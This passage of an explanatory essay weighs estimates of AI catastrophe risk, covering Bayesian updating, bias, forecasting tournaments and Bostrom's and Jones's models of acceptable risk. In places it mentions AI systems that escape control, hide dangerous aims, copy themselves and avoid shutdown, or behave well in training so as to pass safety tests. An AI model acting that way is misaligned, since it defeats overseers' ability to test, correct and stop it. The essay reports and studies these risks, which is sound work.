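2. List several observations that might be made by a fixed date, including some that would lower the estimate.
3. For each one, write down how likely it is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false.
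4. Calculate the credence that would follow if the observation were made and if it were not, and consider whether both seem right.

Elena's list might look like this. All the probabilities are invented, and each row starts from her original 10%.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if it isn't | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
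| An AI system escapes control and does over $1 billion of damage | 40% | 20% | 18.2% | 7.7% |
| Auditors find that a widely used model has been hiding a dangerous aim | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
| Researchers find a reliable way to detect hidden aims | 20% | 40% | 5.3% | 12.9% |

In the last step, Elena should picture the first event in some detail, with the company's name in the news and the damage still growing. This is the step most likely to catch the mistake in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example. If she expects to be at 40% by then, her table is wrong. She may have underestimated how strong the evidence would be, or her 10% may be too low. She can correct either one now.

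Finding observations that would change people's minds takes some work. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, using a method it calls conditional trees. It found initial evidence that such interviews can produce more informative questions than the usual methods.

If two events on the list happen, Elena can combine their effects on her odds only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Her 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The first event doubles the odds and the second triples them, giving 6 to 9, or 40%. That is too high if both events came from the same fault in the same model. Counting the same news more than once is a simpler version of this error. If Elena read about one escape in three newspapers and doubled her odds each time, she would reach 47% instead of 18.2%, and her pessimism would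 seem to have grown steadily as the evidence came in.

Elena's mood may also change her answer from one day to the next, as Carlsmith found with his own estimate. Grace suggested to him that people may keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. Elena could therefore estimate her starting credence on several days and use the average.

Some events will not be on her list, and she may meet a new argument or notice that her first estimate never made sense. She shouldn't keep a bad number for the sake of consistency. Carlsmith says that someone who once gave a one-in-five-million chance of catastrophe, and now finds 20% reasonable, should admit the mistake and change the estimate. But it helps to record such a change as a correction. Otherwise other people may take it for a response to new evidence about AI and raise their own estimates.

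## What distorts judgement, and why debate has not produced agreement

People can follow every rule of probability and still estimate AI risk badly, because their hopes, fears, friends and employers influence the numbers they start from. Most of these influences can push an estimate either up or down, so accusing one side of bias does little to show who is right. Researchers have brought worried and unworried people together to debate, sometimes for months, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

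### Hope and dread

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American college students to compare their futures with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely to own a home and less likely to have a heart attack or get divorced, which cannot be true of the average student. This *optimism bias* makes it easy to assume that disasters happen to other people. Wishful thinking has a similar effect when the truth would be painful, and Bengio admits it affected him this way.

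Dread has the opposite effect. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reports that students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. People fear a hazard more if it is new, hard to control and able to kill many people at once, even if it has killed few so far. An AI catastrophe fits this description. The fear is not always a mistake, because such a hazard may kill far more people in future than it has in the past.

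Yudkowsky collected many findings of this kind in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one study, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Yudkowsky worried that this habit makes people too calm about extinction, since nobody can remember one. The same habit can also make people too alarmed, because an attack by 700 AI agents is much easier to remember than millions of days when AI systems worked uneventfully.

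In another experiment described in his essay, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks to be smaller, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. They seem to have based both judgements on a single feeling about the technology. In the same way, someone who likes AI may underrate its dangers, and someone who hates it may underrate what it could do for medicine. A very powerful technology could easily have both large benefits and large risks.

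None of these experiments asked about AI. The public survey that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament is a more direct test. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader points out that people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages (1 in 20 million instead of 5%). The reader suggests that percentages make people think of ordinary events, while odds make them think of lotteries. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that they expected it to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters. Until somebody measures that, we can learn almost nothing from a very low or very high figure given by a person who has never thought about the subject.

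### Strange ideas and worried friends

People also look to others to judge whether something is dangerous. In a 1968 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the people sitting alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. A person who hears that machines may kill everyone may dismiss the idea for the same reason if nobody around them seems alarmed.

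AI experts as a group no longer dismiss catastrophic risks from AI. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks.

The same habit of following others produces alarm in a group where everyone is afraid. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who once took part in a rationality camp for young people, gives an example in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He noticed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives. He thinks that separating people from their normal lives makes them more willing to accept unusual ideas, whether true or false. This is one person's observation, and people who move there also learn more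 about AI, which could change their minds for good reasons.

Sempere's more general worry is that people hear a lopsided selection of arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years working out arguments that AI is dangerous, and he knew of no community that had put as much effort into finding arguments against. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer who raises an objection therefore meets someone with a prepared answer, and may conclude that all the objections are weak. One of his fellow forecasters compares this to religious apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time critics.

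The same forecaster admits that defenders of evolution also had a prepared answer to every creationist objection, and they were right. So winning most of the arguments is weak evidence for a claim when its defenders have done nearly all the preparation, but that imbalance doesn't show that the claim is false. The imbalance has also shrunk since 2023. Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out detailed objections, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars have a strong incentive to look for more.

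### Who gains from alarm or reassurance

Interests can affect what people honestly believe. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments in which students read the evidence from a real accident case and predicted how much a judge would award. Students playing the injured person predicted much larger awards than those playing the defendant, even though they could earn money for an accurate prediction. The gap was much smaller when they learned their roles only after reading the evidence. People in the AI debate have often built careers on their positions, which gives them a stronger interest than the students had in roles they held for less than an hour.

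The experiment did not concern AI, and nobody's interests there point in only one direction:

| Who | How alarm might help them | How reassurance might help them |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | It makes their products sound powerful, and strict rules might keep out smaller rivals | It keeps away regulators, lawsuits and nervous customers |
| Campaigners and safety researchers | It attracts donations, recruits and attention | It helps those who want attention for other harms, such as surveillance or lost jobs |
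| Company staff | It earns respect among worried colleagues, and safety teams need a danger to work on | It protects their jobs, their shares and their good opinion of themselves |

As an example from the campaigning side, Sempere quotes a co-founder of CFAR, which ran workshops on clear thinking. The co-founder said after leaving that the workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. This is a serious accusation, but it is one former insider's account of one organisation.

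Since people can find a motive for almost any statement, it's more useful to ask what the speaker stood to lose by making it. Coxon lost his shares because of his warning, and an employee who publicly called the danger exaggerated might lose friends in the safety community. But even sincere people may be under pressures they don't notice.

### Chains of imperfect concepts

Sempere also doubts the concepts in the main argument for catastrophe. Much of it dates from the 2000s, when researchers imagined idealised agents that calculate the best way to reach a fixed goal. He isn't sure how far ideas such as alien values, a desire for total control, secret long-term plans or self-improvement apply to modern systems, which learn from human writing. He agrees that a machine with unlimited power would be dangerous, but this doesn't show that machines built in the next few decades will be.

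He compares the argument to one for taxing land. The amount of land is fixed, so a tax on its value should not discourage anyone from doing anything useful. The reasoning seems sound, but somebody has to estimate what each plot would be worth without its buildings, and mistakes could cause the waste the tax was meant to avoid. The concept of "land value" may not be good enough for calculating the tax, even though it is good enough for the argument.

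We can put rough numbers on this doubt. Suppose an argument gives an 80% chance of catastrophe but relies on four concepts, each with an 85% chance of fitting the real world well enough, independently of the others. All four then fit with a probability of about 52%. If one would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the estimate becomes

0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 10% ≈ 46%

The second term is easy to forget. If the concepts fail, the estimate of risk falls to what one would believe without them, which need not be zero. Sempere includes this term in the method he recommends to other forecasters. He put his own estimate of catastrophe at around 10%, and he was arguing against people who gave 70% or more.

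A defender of the argument could reply that bad concepts may lead people to overlook real dangers as well as imagine false ones. Gradual disempowerment, for example, could happen without any machine having secret plans, and few people had described it carefully when the original arguments appeared. Some of the old concepts may also fit better than Sempere expected, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were modern systems trained on human writing. Hopeful arguments have the same weakness, since nobody knows exactly what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do. Doubt about the concepts is therefore a reason to avoid near-certainty in either direction, but it helps much less in choosing between 2% and 20%.

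Sempere disagrees with Soares about estimates that break the risk into steps. Sempere felt social pressure to accept that this method always makes the risk look too small, but he would rather give some probability to that view and some to the possibility that AI really does have to pass several hurdles before it can destroy humanity.

### The tournament of 2022

If bias and ignorance caused most of the disagreement about AI, discussion among well-informed people ought to reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in subjects such as nuclear weapons and biology. They first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then worked in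 separate groups of superforecasters and experts before the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate people, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about the years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate of these predictions scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had a reason both to understand the other side and to persuade it.

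Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. Extinction here means that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Deaths of over 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
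| Deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but about eight times for 2100, so some of the disagreement is about timing. Different expectations about AGI explain little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high, compared with nine times before.

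The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When Hadshar's colleagues asked them how to divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of debate. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed all the evidence neutrally, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them for decades. As evidence for this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

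Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that some of them simply think the world is more fragile.

The format may also have discouraged real discussion. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The experts were an unusual sample, too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long taken AI risk seriously.

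### Whose forecasts came true

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6%.

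This is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but the four surprises share a cause, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right on two difficult tests and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test.

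Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much of green technology, and neither did better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction risk, so we can't yet use a good three-year record to decide whom to believe about 2100. The next large set of answers comes in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

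### Sceptics and worried experts work together

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts. Open Philanthropy, which also funds much work on AI safety, paid for the project and referred some of the worried group. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking by video, while the typical worried participant spent 31.

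They estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
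| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of the public's new interest in AI risk after GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no sign that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on it.

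The groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The attack on Hugging Face resembles part of this scenario, though it did not show that the agents could resist a shutdown.

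Most of the disagreement concerned the more distant future. The groups differed on how soon AI will be far better than people at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill every human, and how well societies will respond. Their forecasts of severe harm over a thousand years were much closer, although severe harm includes outcomes less bad than extinction, such as a lasting fall in well-being. Many sceptics expect serious trouble from AI, but centuries later. One sceptic thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance that most people die in the same way as to a 25% chance.

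These differences rested on two views of how the world works. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. No result by 2030 can show which of these facts about the past is the better guide to AI.

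### An evening at Harvard

People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it for about 35 more with Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience gave before and after.

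The question was adapted from an AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The rise in the median exaggerates the change, because most people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

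The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two researchers, so some listeners may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing him. The study is still a useful contrast with the adversarial collaboration. Near-beginners moved by about 12 percentage points in an hour, while experienced sceptics moved by 0.02 in eight weeks. Perhaps people with experience are stubborn, or perhaps they had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The audience also became more confident on average, which is worrying after a single evening with one main speaker.

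### What to do when informed people disagree

One response is to average the estimates. This often works, and in the tournament the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But the result depends on the kind of average. The mean of the final estimates, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. If we instead convert both to odds, multiply them and take the square root, we get odds that correspond to a probability of about 1.7%. Any average also depends on whom the organisers invite, and it cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share, such as underestimating how fast AI will progress.

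Sometimes the right answer isn't between the estimates at all. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) repeats an example from Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters. Ten advisers each tell a president that a mission has a 70% chance of success. If they have all read the same report, the president should believe 70%. But if each has separate evidence, they support one another and the chance is higher. Starting from even odds, just two independent advisers would justify

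(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or about 84%

By the same reasoning, low forecasts from people with separate evidence should combine into an even lower one. People who study AI risk share most of their evidence, so this correction should probably be small.

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* raises a deeper problem for averaging. He thinks we should give other people's views as much weight as our own if, before the dispute, we would have expected them to be as reliable as we are. In large disputes we often have no such expectation, because the other side also disagrees with us about all the closely related questions. Sceptics who distrust long theoretical arguments have a reason to distrust people who rely on them, and the worried group can give a similar reason for distrusting people who expect the world to change slowly.

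Another response is to trust whoever has the best record. That is sensible for questions about the next year or two, where superforecasters earned their reputation, but nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One possible substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts. Those who did best at it gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may know.

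The remaining method is to judge the arguments oneself. It is the only one that lets a reader work out how to respond when something new happens, but it is also the most exposed to the biases described above. A beginner who hears one side first may mistake a well-rehearsed argument for a correct one. The participants in the adversarial collaboration judged the arguments carefully for weeks and still ended up far apart, so at least one group must have judged badly.

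The best approach is to use each method where it is strongest. Track records and averages can help with the early steps, such as how fast AI will improve. For the later steps, a reader has to judge the arguments and then allow for the chance of having judged them wrongly. Suppose someone sides with the sceptics but gives the worried group a one-in-ten chance of having the right estimate:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

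This is nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure. Almost all of it comes from the trust given to the worried group, so the amount of trust deserves the most thought. If naming a high figure were enough to earn trust, anyone predicting doom could raise our estimate. Trust therefore has to rest on something else, such as successful predictions or a willingness to say in advance what would change one's mind. The worried experts have earned some, since they came closer on the speed of AI progress, and other researchers who share their fears predicted much of the misbehaviour of 2026. But they have had no comparable success yet in predicting that misbehaving machines would go on to end humanity.

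## How much risk the benefits would justify for people now alive

People can agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to accept it. Few would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but many patients would accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation that might cure a fatal disease. How much risk the benefits of AGI would justify depends on what people stand to gain, what will happen to them without it, and whose interests count. A *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. An *impersonal view* also counts the value of lives that might come to exist. Very large risks can look reasonable on a person-affecting view, because everyone now alive will die within about a century if nothing changes.

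### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rejects the comparison because declining to build it would not keep people safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death but brings many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die while waiting.

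### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which means a chance of about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises average life expectancy if

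(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. A constant yearly chance of death *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

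*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after success is twice as good as now, the limits of 97% and 33% rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy under these assumptions. Some readers took it as a recommendation, but Bostrom has replied that he did not mean to call such a risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out much that matters, including how people value very long lives.

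The figure of 1,400 years is an assumption about what superintelligence could do, and no medical evidence supports it yet. Bostrom considers it cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much smaller gain from AI. Its median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is only ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. A gain of ten years would justify a risk of up to 20%.

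Someone who thinks 1,400 years is unlikely may still get a very high limit. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and a 90% chance of bringing 60. The average is 194 years, so the limit is 1 − 40/194, or 79%. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from an outcome that probably won't happen even if the launch succeeds. Many people would refuse to stake their lives on it, and the simple model doesn't account for their reluctance.

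### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also launch later, after more alignment research. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a constant relative rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is

*p* = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*)

Now consider someone who could launch today or wait for a small fraction of a year, *dt*. Waiting has three effects:

- The person gains *dt* years of ordinary life before the launch.
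- The risk falls by *rp* × *dt*. Success is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so this adds *rp* × *dt*/*m*₁ years.
- The person has a chance of *m*₀ × *dt* of dying before the launch, and would then lose the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that launching today offers on average.

It is best to launch when the gains from waiting no longer exceed the loss. Dividing everything by *dt* gives

1 + *rp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

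*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Bostrom gets the same result in his Appendix A, where he writes out the whole expected lifespan and sets its derivative to zero. He states it as a waiting time:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

This is how long the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to the level at which launching is best. If the risk is already below that level, there is no reason to wait. With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these waits:

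| *r* | Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19.4% | 9.5 years |
| 0.01 | 1% | 69.4% | None |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the risk so low that further waiting gains little, and with slow progress people die faster than the launch becomes safer. In the last row, a year's wait lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of the people waiting die. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at a little under ten years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

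In the middle row, waiting 9.5 years raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to 0.3%, but more than 70% of the people alive at the start would have died by then, and the average would be about 430 years.

The table of such waits in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appears to contain one error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, the same as the neighbouring entry for 80%, but the formula gives about 31 years.

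A more serious problem is that the model gives everyone, at every age, a 2.5% yearly chance of death. Most people's chance is much lower now and will be much higher later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. With a death rate of 0.8% and *r* at 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 7%, which takes 20 years from a starting risk of 50%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 9.5 and 20 years. The model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay.

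### Impatience, diminishing returns and the worse off

Many economists give benefits less weight the further off they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, benefits centuries away count for almost nothing. A life with a constant yearly chance of death *m* is then worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years, which is about 18 for a life expectancy of 40 years and 33 for one of 1,400. The highest risk the benefits would justify for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%.

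Discounting the future usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of a successful launch more than the value of the life people already have. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, people who discount the future have a reason to want the launch sooner.

People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from research on how people value health and length of life. His tables give these waits for a starting risk of 50%:

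| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions when safety progress is slow, but hardly at all when it is fast. Nobody has measured how fast the risk of catastrophe is falling, or shown that it is falling at all.

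The power of 0.74 may also be too generous to long lives. Doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or 1.67, so a person with these preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would take such a gamble on a coin flip. For someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death, the power has to be about 0.152. Even without discounting, the limit for a life of 1,400 years is then

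1 − (40/1,400)^0.152 ≈ 42%

The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. If *r* is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50%, someone with ten years left should want to launch almost at once, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 13 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. *Prioritarians*, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, should therefore favour an earlier date than the average suggests.

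The conclusion would reverse if years beyond about seventy added little to a life, because the old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom thinks this idea is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. People who are already old and ill evidently still value their time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health.

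### A pause just before deployment

A year of safety research may achieve more at some times than at others. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built it, they can test the real system before deploying it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower and slower after that. He sums up the best plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": under many of his parameter settings, it is best to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it. In several scenarios it is also worth reaching AGI sooner, so that the period of rapid progress begins sooner.

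Developers could also use test results to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 50% risk would pass three in a row 12.5% of the time, and one with a 5% risk would do so 86% of the time. Three passes would therefore be strong evidence that a system has the lower risk. Launching earlier after good results and later after bad ones works better than fixing the date in advance.

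This assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A system that behaves well in training to protect its own goals, as Hubinger fears, might pass them all, and its results would then be almost no evidence of safety. The burst of rapid progress is also a guess, although Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers gives it some support.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Work might move to military projects or to less careful countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts any current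 lead at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### When the benefit is money

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. He published the model first as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and then in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

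In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration and chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (1% × 6), so people should continue. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and they should never start.

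As people grow richer, extra consumption means less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a total risk of 4%.

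A fuller version has a single risk at the start, and growth of 2% a year if people do without AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

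Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or more, because well-being then has a ceiling. If γ is 2, present well-being is 6 on Jones's scale and can never rise above 7. With ordinary growth alone, its discounted average over the future would be 6.5, so the largest risk that infinite wealth could justify is 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7%.

Longer life changes the answer because it doesn't run into this ceiling. Jones lets AI halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At his effective discount rate of 1%, those lives are worth 50 and about 67 years. The extra years alone justify a risk of

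1 − 50/66.7 ≈ 25%

So when γ is 2 or 3, nearly all the acceptable risk in the last two columns comes from longer life. Apart from discounting, Jones's model has no diminishing returns to extra years of life, and adding them would lower the 25%.

The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10%. That is about twice the risk that 10% growth would justify if γ is 2, but well below the risk that would be justified if AI also halved the death rate. People who share that estimate could therefore disagree about launching only because they disagree about whether AI can slow ageing.

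Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. The post's original results contained a coding error. In the results from the corrected code of August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Unlike a patient who consents to surgery on their own body, whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk for more than eight billion people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Developers do not have that agreement, and in the American poll of September 2026, more people supported a pause than supported continuing.

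A vote wouldn't remove the problem entirely. If most people agreed to a launch, the rest would face a risk of death that they had refused. If most people said no, someone dying of cancer might lose their only chance of a cure. Hospitals avoid this conflict because each patient can decide separately, which isn't possible with a launch. In most moral traditions, killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a delay, though the deaths during a delay still matter.

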